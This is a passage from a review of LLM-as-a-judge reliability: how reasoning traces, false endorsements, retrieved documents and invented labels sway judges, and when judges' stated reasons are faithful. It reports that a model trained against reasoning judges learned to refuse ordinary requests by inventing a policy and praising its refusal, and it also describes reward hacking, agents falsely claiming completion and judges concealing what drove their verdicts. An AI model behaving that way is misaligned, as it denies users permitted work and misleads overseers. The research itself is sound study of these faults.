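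Adding more false sentences lowered pass rates further in most cases, but not steadily. GPT-4o accepted 8.6% of the answers with two false sentences, 7.8% of those labeled as having three, and 23.4% of those labeled as having all four. The last two labels may be swapped, since the text printed for the "three" version contains four false sentences and the text for the "all" version contains three. Switching them doesn't produce a steady trend either. Tu and colleagues suggest that the type of error may matter as well as the number.

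The sentences usually had less effect at the end of the trace. With them there, Qwen3-32B accepted slightly more answers than it did with intact traces, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every answer wherever the sentences were. Tu and colleagues compare the judges to human readers, who may dismiss a whole argument if it starts with an error but still trust the earlier steps if the error comes last.

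This seems to conflict with the maths experiment, in which two of the three judges were worse at catching early faults. But Mittal and Arike used subtle faults, while four sentences about bones and oceans are hard to miss. Early faults may damage a trace's credibility more than later ones when the judge notices them, but be easier to overlook when they are subtle. That would support the early-error explanation, since nothing else in the "21 Guns" trace reveals the mistake about the album.

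### Signs of reflection and false endorsements

Even a few words can affect a verdict. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, built a test called THEATER to measure how much superficial signs of reasoning sway a judge. They asked 17 models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI to pick the better of two options. Four sets of 100 pairs came from factual questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. Another four came from preference data, in which one response in each pair is marked as preferred.

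In one experiment, the researchers placed a short phrase between the two options. The phrase suggested hesitation or second thoughts but gave no argument. They report that accuracy fell by 2 to 9 percentage points on the factual sets and by up to 10 to 15 points on the most vulnerable preference sets. Their published accuracy figures imply somewhat smaller average losses, about 1 to 7 points on the factual sets and 2 to 10 on the preference sets.

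The wrong option always came second in this experiment, directly after the phrase, so the models may have shifted towards whatever followed a sign of reflection. Wang and colleagues explain the result this way. Such a shift differs slightly from mistaking the phrase for good reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers followed the two options with a passage supporting the wrong one. The passage was a brief endorsement with no real argument, an argument in several steps, or text that began with one view and then switched to another. The brief endorsement generally lowered accuracy the most. The table shows average accuracy on the two sets they studied most closely, Truthy-DPO (a preference set) and chemistry. "Reasoning models" here are judges that write out reasoning before they choose.

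| Judges and questions | Brief endorsement | Longer argument | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard models, Truthy-DPO | 49% | 60% | 56% |
| Reasoning models, Truthy-DPO | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| Standard models, chemistry | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Reasoning models, chemistry | 55% | 59% | 58% |

On Truthy-DPO, judges clearly did worst with the brief endorsement. In chemistry, the choice of passage made little difference on average, but the effect varied by model. GPT-4o scored 55% with the brief endorsement and 74% with the change of mind, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 59% to 41%. An argument may contain claims that a capable judge can refute but a weaker one believes, whereas a bare endorsement contains nothing to check. However, one of the smallest models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with the longer passages, so the pattern isn't consistent.

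These passages reduced accuracy far more than the signs of reflection did. With nothing added, standard models had scored 78% in chemistry and reasoning models 76%, so the passages lowered their scores by roughly 17 to 39 points. The comparison is approximate because the order of the options was random only in the second experiment. GPT-5, released in August 2025, picked the correct chemistry answer only 58% to 64% of the time, while guessing would score 50%.

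LLM judges have a similar weakness when they evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's stated reasoning can make judges mistake far more failures for successes.

### Do warnings in the prompt help?

Wang and colleagues tried two prompts to reduce the judge's bias. In one, they told the judge to look past presentation and check the logic, and in the other, to consider whether superficial features were influencing it. In tests of the bias caused by signs of reflection, the prompts raised average accuracy in chemistry by up to 10 points.

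The gains may overstate how much the prompts reduced the bias. With the prompts, reasoning models scored 86% to 87% in one condition, above the 76% they scored with no misleading phrase, so the prompts may have made them better at chemistry in general. Almost half of the gain from the warning prompt also came from a single model, whose score rose from 45% to 87%.

The warning prompt raised average chemistry scores by 4 to 9 points against the false endorsements and arguments, only a small part of what the models had lost.

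On Truthy-DPO the prompts often failed, and self-reflection lowered the reasoning models' average from 69% to 61%. But the whole drop came from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%, while the average of the other nine models didn't change. The correct option always came first in this experiment, so o1-mini may have switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. The result is poor evidence that reflection generally harms judges on subjective questions.

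### A case for only one answer

A trace usually ends up arguing for the answer the model gives, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model writes a convincing case for 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and 30% of its answers are correct. A convincing case should then raise the probability that an answer is correct only from 30% to about 33%. A judge that wrongly treats convincing cases as three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones would raise it to about 56% and accept the answer.

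To avoid this mistake, the judge would have to consider what the model could have written to support a different answer. Both people and models are poor at noticing what reasoning leaves out. In the study by Park and colleagues, readers reported an error in 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those that skipped an essential step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound traces. Models given the same task were also much worse at detecting omissions than the other errors.

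Mittal and Arike found similar leniency in maths. When they deleted 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions, the judges still rated their completeness at 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 on average. GPT-4.1, one of these lenient judges, gave the same solutions 2.2 when it could see what was missing. This lower score is still a model's rating, not a human standard.

There is less evidence on how judges are affected when a trace leaves out alternative answers than when it leaves out a step. Tu and colleagues present the Toyota trace, which mentions the listed year, as a case where strong judges used the reasoning well. The "21 Guns" trace, which misled weak judges, never suggests another name in the published extract. In THEATER's results on Truthy-DPO, passages that considered both options before choosing the wrong one did less harm than brief endorsements, but the chemistry results did not show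 this consistently.

A better test would show judges the same trace with and without its discussion of other answers. Until someone runs that test, it will be hard to tell whether DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled even the strong judges because they were well written or because they gave the judges no other answer to consider.

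## Does the reasoning still help when the judge has source documents?

A judge without source documents can't refute a claim in a trace if it hasn't learned the relevant facts. Many question-answering systems reduce this problem by giving the judge the same passages that a search program found for the answering model. If one of them gives the year Toyota entered the United States, the judge can look it up. The judge still has no reference answer, so it has to find the relevant passage and work out what follows from it.

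The judge's task usually changes as well. It judges whether the passages support the answer rather than whether the answer is true. A supported answer can be false if it repeats a passage's mistake, and the passages may not support something the model correctly remembered.

### What the documents add

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that a judge could find only by reading the documents. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once it could also read the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

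The researchers, from a company called Hosho, also tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims that people have marked as supported or unsupported by a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Random guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. If the judges were equally likely to misjudge both kinds of claim, their likelihood ratios rose from about 1.4 to between 3.4 and 3.9.

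Part of this gain has little to do with factuality, because judges without the document had to guess what it contained, and a true claim that it didn't mention counted as an error. The judges also needed the right text. In other tests by Kumar and colleagues, judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as they did with the full source, while a plausible but wrong document led to many more false alarms.

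In the simple model of a judge used earlier, documents raise k, the share of answers that the judge can check, so the answering model's reasoning has less to add. The reasoning might also mislead the judge less often, but perhaps not, because traces made Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o accept many wrong answers that they had rejected when judging from memory.

### Changing only the rationale

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested this by changing the rationale while keeping the passages and the answer the same. They used 400 multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages: 200 from MuSiQue and 100 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, wrote the answers and rationales and also acted as the judge. The judge returned a final answer, which could differ from the one it received, and said whether the evidence supported it.

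The judge assessed each answer under five conditions: with no rationale, with the original, with a harmless paraphrase, and with each of two corrupted versions. One corrupted version replaced a key fact, such as a person, place or date, with an incompatible one. The other pointed to a different answer. The table shows how often the judge rated an answer as supported when it was also instructed to check the rationale.

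| Rationale in the judge's prompt | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 97% | 93% |
| Original | 85.5% | 100% | 93% |
| Harmless paraphrase | 84.5% | 99% | 93% |
| Key fact replaced | 46.5% | 66% | 42% |
| Different answer implied | 45.0% | 65% | 48% |

The original rationales barely changed the totals. They also changed the accuracy of the judge's final answers by at most one percentage point on each dataset. The prompt already contained the passages and a proposed answer, so the rationales seem to have added little to help the judge find a better one.

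The totals hide some changes in individual verdicts. On MuSiQue, the original rationale changed 28 of the 200 support verdicts (14%). The totals imply that 15 answers lost the judge's support and 13 gained it. Only 3% of the MuSiQue verdicts changed when Zhang and Wu ran the same prompt twice, so most of the 28 changes were probably due to the rationale. The paper doesn't report whether the new verdicts were better than the old ones.

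The judge's support verdicts were also a poor guide to correctness. On MuSiQue, the judge called 85.5% of the answers supported when it saw the original rationales, but only 52.0% matched the reference. It must therefore have called at least two thirds of the non-matching answers supported. Some of these were correct but worded differently from the reference, so the strict matching counted them as wrong. On HotpotQA, the judge called all 100 answers supported, so its verdicts couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

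Corrupted rationales changed the support verdict in 34% to 55% of cases, compared with at most 4% for harmless paraphrases. When the support verdict changed, the final answer also changed in only 3% to 35% of cases.

The instruction to check the rationale explains part of the effect, but the judge still took the rationale into account without it. When the researchers asked only whether the evidence supported the answer, corrupted rationales changed 10% to 22% of verdicts, while paraphrases changed at most 2.5%.

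On HotpotQA, corrupted rationales changed 75% to 77% of Qwen3.7-Plus's verdicts but 28% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. On MuSiQue, replacing a key fact tended to change more verdicts when the question required more facts. It changed 37.5% of verdicts on two-fact questions and 48.5% on four-fact questions, although there were only 33 four-fact questions.

A smaller test used SciFact, in which the model has to say whether evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim. This task is closer to fact-checking because the model's answer is a verdict on the claim. Corrupted rationales changed the verdict in 34% to 45% of cases.

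### Correct answers with bad rationales

Zhang and Wu identify two failures. In one, the judge rejects a correct answer because its rationale is bad. For example, the judge stopped supporting a correct answer when its rationale was corrupted to say that Fiorello La Guardia was mayor of Chicago instead of New York. In the other, the judge accepts an answer despite its corrupted rationale, as it did when a rationale placed the headquarters of Universal Music Group in New York City instead of Santa Monica.

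The right verdict depends on what the judge was asked to assess. In the Universal Music case, the answer was correct and the passages still supported it, so a judge asked only about the answer was right to accept it. A judge asked to approve everything the user would read should have objected to the claim about the headquarters. In the La Guardia case, rejecting the whole output was reasonable, but rejecting the answer was a mistake.

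To see how common these failures were, the researchers checked 48 corrupted rationales by hand and found that 42 contained a valid corruption. The judge rejected a correct answer in 13 of these and accepted a corrupted rationale in 16. In the other 13, rejection was appropriate or the corruption had also changed whether the answer was correct. With so few cases, the true rate of accepting corrupted rationales could be from about 25% to 53%.

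A person also assessed 50 outputs without knowing the judge's verdicts. In 20 of them, a corrupted rationale had led the judge to withdraw its support, and the person agreed with the judge in 19. In another 10, the judge had accepted a corrupted rationale, and the person rejected the output or called it unclear in 9. Zhang and Wu deliberately included many such cases, so the sample can't show how accurate the judge is overall. The person assessed each output together with its rationale, so a rejection doesn't mean that the answer was wrong.

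Natural rationales contain similar mistakes, but less often. Of 100 that the researchers had not altered, 11 misrepresented the evidence, and 8 of those came from MuSiQue. If such mistakes had the same effect as the planted ones, roughly 3% of all answers would be correct but rejected because of their rationales.

The researchers also planted mistakes in the rationales for both correct and wrong answers, so the mistakes were unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Distrusting an answer because of a planted mistake could only add noise to the judge's verdicts. Natural mistakes may be more common when the answer is wrong, in which case a judge could become more accurate by taking them into account.

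### Separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale

A single verdict doesn't show whether the judge objects to the answer or to the rationale. Zhang and Wu therefore repeated the HotpotQA test, asking the judge separately whether the evidence supported the answer, whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence, and whether the output as a whole was supported.

| Rationale | Single verdict: supported | Answer supported | Rationale faithful | Whole output supported |
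|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Key fact replaced | 66% | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| Different answer implied | 65% | 84% | 11% | 9% |

Splitting the verdict protected many answers from a bad rationale. Support for the answer fell by 10 points instead of 34 when a key fact was wrong, and by 16 points instead of 35 when the rationale implied a different answer. The remaining drops suggest that the judge didn't keep the two questions completely separate.

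It also showed that the judge could recognize many corruptions its single verdict had missed. The judge had originally supported 66 answers despite a wrong key fact, and it now marked the rationales for 54 of them as unfaithful. About one in eight corruptions in the hand-checked sample wasn't valid, so the judge may have caught nearly all of the real ones. Asking separately about the rationale presumably made the judge check more closely. The test covered only 100 questions from one dataset.

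### A judge that largely ignored the rationale

Zhang and Wu also tried a judge from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which reasons before giving its verdict. Corrupted rationales changed only 2% to 8% of its support verdicts, and paraphrases changed none. They suggest that the judge used the passages to work out whether the answer was supported and discounted the rationale, but they couldn't observe this directly.

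They describe the result as a possible failure, because there is no benefit in passing on a rationale if the judge ignores it. For someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, it looks more like a success. The rationale had hardly helped the ordinary judge's accuracy either, so ignoring it lost little. But users who also read the rationale would get no warning when it was wrong.

### Records of what the model looked up

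An AI agent that searches files or the web leaves a record of its actions and the text they returned. This record can be much better evidence than a recollection in a trace, because the returned text comes from the search tool rather than the answering model. In its trace, the model can write that a company history gives the year 1957 even if no such history exists.

The model in the earlier example argued convincingly for 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so a convincing trace has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the record contains a passage stating the answer in 90% of the correct cases but only 5% of the wrong ones, finding such a passage is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 18.

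*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared a judge that saw an agent's record with one that saw only the question and answer. Three models, which could list folders and open files, had to find where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. In one case, a model asked to find a function in the plotting library Matplotlib listed three folders, opened no files and named a plausible but wrong location. A judge could tell from the record, but not from the answer alone, that the model had guessed.

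DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge in both conditions, but it assessed whether every claim in the answer was supported when it had the record, and whether the answer was correct when it did not. The table shows how well it did without the record when the models had ordinary instructions. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published figures and assume that "precision" means the share of accepted answers that were correct.

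| Answering model | Share of all answers correct | Share of accepted answers correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 11.5% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% | 76.6% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 87.5% | 7.1 |

The judge's memory of these projects helped with the larger models' answers but was almost useless for those of the smallest.

No comparable figures exist for the judge that saw the record. Elkoussy and Perez report its recall against incorrect answers as 14.0% with ordinary instructions and 9.6% with stricter ones, but these figures seem to be the share of answers the judge called supported among those that passed an automatic check. An answer passed if every file, function and other name in it appeared in a file the model had opened. Recall that low would mean the judge missed most of the errors, yet it called only 6.4% of all answers supported, so it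 must have rejected about 90% or more of the incorrect ones.

The results show that many correct answers can lack full support in the record. With ordinary instructions, half of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were correct, but the judge with the record found every claim supported in only about 2% of all the answers. Users who took its verdicts as judgments of truth would have rejected at least 95% of the correct answers. One reason may be that a long answer fails when a single incidental detail is missing from the record. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the record makes a judge better at telling true answers from false ones, although the Matplotlib case shows how it could.

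### When the record itself misleads

Retrieved text can also be incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, its search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" because it had stopped at 20, although the archive held 4,772. An answer saying that the archive held exactly 20 would match the tool's output but be false.

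Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on omissions of this kind and gave them to three judges, with either the original tool output or a version that included the missing information. The judges accepted the false answers in all 90 trials with the original output and rejected them in all 90 with the fuller version. He chose cases with known faults, so the result shows that an incomplete record can mislead a judge but doesn't measure how often this happens.

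The wording of the judge's task mattered too. In another test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had actually written. When judges saw the original output, they accepted 96% when asked whether the answers were supported and 98% when asked whether they were correct. When they also saw the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported but none as correct. A judge asked only about support may treat the extra facts as irrelevant.

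A record can mislead a judge even when it contains the necessary information. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an agent had falsely claimed to have completed a task. The best set-up ranked a real success above a false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, even when the actions had changed nothing. A checklist explaining this mistake improved GPT-4o's score from 39% to 54%.

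### Checking the trace against sources

If the answering model worked from memory, someone can still check the claims in its trace against outside sources. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking to Recall*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 factual questions from each of SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, 100 times per question. A language model extracted the facts from each trace, leaving out restatements of the question and statements that gave away the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each fact separately with web search.

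The researchers called a trace clean if all of its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They discarded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker couldn't verify.

| Questions | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Natural mistakes in a trace are therefore evidence against the answer, unlike the mistakes Zhang and Wu planted. On SimpleQA-Verified, the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high after a clean trace as after one with mistakes, and on EntityQuestions they were about five times as high. But 58.6% of the SimpleQA-Verified answers that followed clean traces were still wrong.

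Hard questions may produce both more mistakes in the trace and more wrong answers. To allow for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They plotted the share of correct answers after hallucinated traces against the share after clean ones and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that hallucinated traces lead to fewer correct answers. However, random error in the shares for clean traces, some based on as few as ten traces, would also lower the slope, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

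A simulation of choosing between traces for the same question better shows the size of the effect. Selecting only traces with correct facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of the gain came from choosing traces that contained any facts. Question difficulty is less of a problem for a judge assessing only one answer, because evidence that the question is hard is also a reason to doubt the answer.

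In a small sample, the automatic checker agreed with people on nearly 100% of the facts it classified. This figure excludes facts it left unclassified, such as vague statements, so its accuracy on everything in a trace would be lower. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether giving the checker's results to an LLM judge improved the judge's verdicts.

False claims in a trace matter less when the model later abandons them. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that first labels each sentence of a trace using retrieved text, then determines whether the model later accepts, corrects or rejects the claim. A judge that counted every false sentence equally would penalize a model for mistakes it later corrected.

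Checking everything is also expensive. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports leaving out web search when labeling traces for TriviaQA because of the cost of running it on every sentence. A judge with search access would often do better to look up the answer first. If a reliable source gives the date Toyota came to the United States, the judge doesn't need to check the trace's claims about the company's founding. Checking the rest of the trace is more useful when the search doesn't settle the answer.

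## Can the judge's own written reasoning be trusted as grounds for its verdict?

LLM judges often write out their reasoning, either before they give a verdict or afterwards to explain it. This reasoning can make a verdict more accurate without showing the real grounds for it. For example, a judge might catch a wrong answer about a lease because it wrote out the calculation. But the same judge might prefer one of two explanations because a label attributes it to an expert, and then write that it chose the clearer one.

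### Are judges that reason first more accurate?

Some models can run with their reasoning switched on or off, so researchers can measure its effect without changing the model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests three small Qwen3 models this way on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. The table shows each model's accuracy without and with reasoning. Random guessing would score 50%.

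| Category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% to 83.0% | 86.5% to 93.0% | 95.1% to 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% to 46.6% | 46.6% to 60.1% | 60.1% to 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% to 48.1% | 71.6% to 71.7% | 84.2% to 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 51.5% to 70.3% | 65.8% to 86.9% | 77.1% to 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the largest model's average across the four categories by 10.5 points, mostly through gains in hard chat and in maths and code. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, so reasoning didn't make up for a lack of basic ability. On safety, a written rubric helped the largest model more than reasoning did, raising its accuracy to 95.3%.

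Reasoning also used computation efficiently. With the largest model, it took about 1.8 times as much computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, added 6.2 points with about 1.4 times the computation.

RewardBench has no category for short factual answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* comes closer, because it compares Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on three collections that include knowledge questions. The gains from reasoning were again clearest in maths and code. On knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the failures, the judge brought irrelevant considerations into its reasoning.

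This is expected, since reasoning can help a judge calculate a lease expense but can't provide a date it never learned. Larger judges also had less to gain from reasoning because they were already more accurate without it.

The number of extra tokens that reasoning uses varies with the material. With reasoning on, a 4-billion-parameter judge used 11.2 times as many tokens on one collection and 3.4 times as many on another. Jayarao and colleagues found smaller multiples, but they measured computation, which probably includes reading the prompt whether reasoning is on or off. *Reasoning Is Not Free* therefore proposes a small program that decides case by case whether the judge should reason. On material similar to the program's training data, this approach was at least as accurate as having the judge always reason, at roughly half the cost.

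Reasoning can also make a judge harder to sway. When Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one response, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 91.8% of the time with reasoning and 86.6% without. In the THEATER tests, reasoning judges resisted false endorsements better than ordinary judges in chemistry but not on preference questions.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges gave the higher score to the answer they preferred in a direct comparison. Judges generally became less consistent when the prompt forbade an explanation before the verdict, although a few of the best models held steady or improved slightly on hard cases. Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a judge can make the same factual error every time.

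### Training other models against a reasoning judge

Developers now train judges specifically to reason. *J1* (2025) and *JudgeLRM* (2025) both describe judges trained this way with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Developers can also use a judge to supply the rewards when they train another model. This tests the judge harder than a fixed set of questions does, because the model in training will tend to find outputs that the judge wrongly rates highly.

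Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard. They trained small Qwen3 judges to predict the score from 0 to 9 that gpt-oss-120b would give a response, so the labels were a model's preferences. Some judges gave the score directly, while others reasoned first. The responses covered many kinds of request, not just factual questions.

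Among versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, those that reasoned more agreed more closely with the standard. Versions that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens scored 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 0.88, so on this evidence a developer might have seen little need for the reasoning.

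The difference appeared when the researchers used the judges to train other models. Models trained against judges that didn't reason received nearly full marks from those judges but low marks from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against the reasoning judges received high marks from both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, which looked like a success.

When the researchers then read the outputs, they found that one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it claimed that a policy forbade such essays, invented the policy's text and added a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. The trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers added rules against it to the prompt. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred this model's creative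 writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

High agreement with the standard therefore did not protect the reasoning judges, because the standard was wrong about these outputs too. The judges may even have inherited its weakness, since they had learned partly by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason without this imitation, its agreement with the standard was only a little lower, at 0.86. Models trained against that judge learned to get high scores from it but not from gpt-oss-120b.

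### Influences that judges don't mention

A judge's verdicts can be accurate even if its written reasons aren't what led to them. Researchers can test for this by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdicts, then measuring whether the verdicts change and whether the written reasons mention it.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judges to pick the better of two responses and then briefly explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added invented labels, such as a date of 2025 for one response and 1950 for the other, and then repeated the test with the labels swapped. Other labels described the response's author by age, gender, ethnicity or education, or as a person, an expert or an LLM.

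The table shows how the date labels affected five of the judges. The shift, in percentage points, is how often a judge picked the first response when it had the recent date, minus how often the judge picked it when it had the old date.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Shift, stories | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
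| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The verdicts of the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories, and its reasons never mentioned the date. Averaged over all labels and judges, verdicts shifted by about 18 points on factual answers, where the reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time, and by about 23 points on stories, where they mentioned it 2% of the time.

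An honest judge needs to mention the date only when it decided the verdict. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points means its choice followed the date labels in at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, and in each of those pairs the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. A judge that always reported this would have mentioned the date in at least 30 of its 200 reasons, but GPT-4o never did. For Gemma and Qwen3, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16% to 19% of reasons. They mentioned the date far more often than that on factual answers, so the paper's title is too harsh on them, but they fell well short of the minimum on stories.

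A label's appearance in a judge's written reasons doesn't prove that it affected the verdict. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons on factual answers, yet Qwen3's verdicts shifted by only 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any of the judges, and gender appeared in none of their reasons.

Some of the labels may also have been relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. A judge that believed such a label could reasonably give it some weight. But it should then say so in its reasoning, because a reader might know that the label is false.

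### Does reasoning before the verdict reveal more?

The judges in that experiment gave the verdict first, so their written reasons could not have influenced it. Reasoning written before the verdict might record more of what the judge considered.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies safety and quality ratings rather than factuality. Of its three judges, one reasons before giving a verdict, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge labelled 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. In one condition, the prompt gave no information about the purpose of the ratings. In the others, the judges read that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained, that low scores would lead to it being permanently removed, or that high scores would lead to it being released to millions of users.

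The largest effect the researchers highlight is a drop of 9.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 rated 33.1% of one group of borderline responses unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when it mentioned release to millions of users. The abstract links this drop to the warnings about retraining and removal, but it comes from the message about release, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. The same message made the same judge slightly stricter on a second group of borderline responses.

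Typical effects were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, depending on the judge and the message. Their detailed results for the two safety tests imply smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Most of the effect came from HarmBench, where 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency and 3 towards strictness. On WildGuard, the other test, 16 moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness.

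The researchers then searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for words related to the messages and report no matches in 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. Because the shifts were so small, an honest judge might have needed to mention the message in only one or two of every hundred verdicts, but even that rate should have produced some matches.

It is suspicious that the search found no matches. Its terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which a judge discussing dangerous chemicals would probably use sometimes, whether or not the message affected it. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts. The search may have missed some of the reasoning. Someone should repeat it, preferably with a person reading a sample, before anyone relies on the claim that the judge never acknowledged the message.

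### When a reason is worth reading

A reader can sometimes use a judge's stated reason without knowing what caused the verdict. Suppose a judge rejects 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States and writes that the company's own history gives 1957. If the reader checks the history and finds 1957, that is good evidence against the answer, even if the judge actually rejected it because the trace sounded hesitant.

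If the judge writes only that it is very confident that 1958 is wrong, the reader has nothing to look up. Such a statement is useful only if the judge's confident verdicts are right more often than its hesitant ones, and testing that requires a set of labeled answers. The image experiment by Cai and colleagues showed that even firm verdicts can be fragile.

Checking the fact a judge cites can make its verdict more reliable as evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge rejects 100 answers and 70 of those rejections are correct. The cited fact is true in 80% of the correct rejections and 20% of the mistaken ones. Among the 62 rejections whose cited fact is true, 56 are correct, or about 90%, compared with 70% of all rejections.

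| Result of checking the cited fact | Correct rejections | Mistaken rejections | Chance that the rejection is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| False | 14 | 24 | 37% |

As with mistakes in an unfaithful trace, the real cause doesn't enter the calculation.

Written reasons can also expose a fault in the judge. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model learned to add demands to the user's request, ones that its own output already met. GPT-4.1 preferred this output, and its written judgment showed that it had treated the added demands as the user's own, which the verdict alone did not show. Knowing this, a developer can try to separate the user's request from the output more clearly. This account rests on an example, so it isn't clear how often a judge's reasons reveal a fault so plainly.

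The date labels provide a similar argument for reading the judge's stated reasons. If Qwen3 writes that it chose an answer because it was newer, a developer learns that the judge can see the date and may decide to remove it. The ethnicity labels show that some of these warnings will be false alarms, but checking one takes little effort.

The case against relying on the judge's written reasons is mostly about what they leave out. A developer who read all 200 of GPT-4o's reasons on factual answers would have found no sign that the date mattered, and might have concluded that the judge ignored it.

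A judge's reasons can also be true but selective. A judge that accepts 1958 might write that Toyota began exporting cars in the 1950s. A reader could confirm this and feel reassured, although it fits 1957 just as well. A cited fact supports the verdict only if it would be less likely to be true if the verdict were wrong. Readers may not check this, especially if confident wording discourages them from looking for errors, as it seemed to in the study by Park and colleagues.

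Checking reasons one at a time also doesn't help much when a judge gives thousands of verdicts that nobody will read. The person relying on them needs to know whether the judge will apply the same standard next time, and a sound reason for one verdict can't show that a label won't decide the next. Swapping the labels and counting how many verdicts change directly tests whether labels affect the verdicts, without relying on the judge's own explanations.

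## How can a judge use the reasoning without being swayed by it?

If a judge can't weigh a trace properly, the simplest safe procedure is to leave the trace out of the prompt, but this loses anything the trace could have revealed, such as the wrong album in the "21 Guns" example. Other procedures try to keep this information while limiting how much the trace sways the judge. They change what the judge sees and when, because warnings in the prompt recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy in the THEATER tests.

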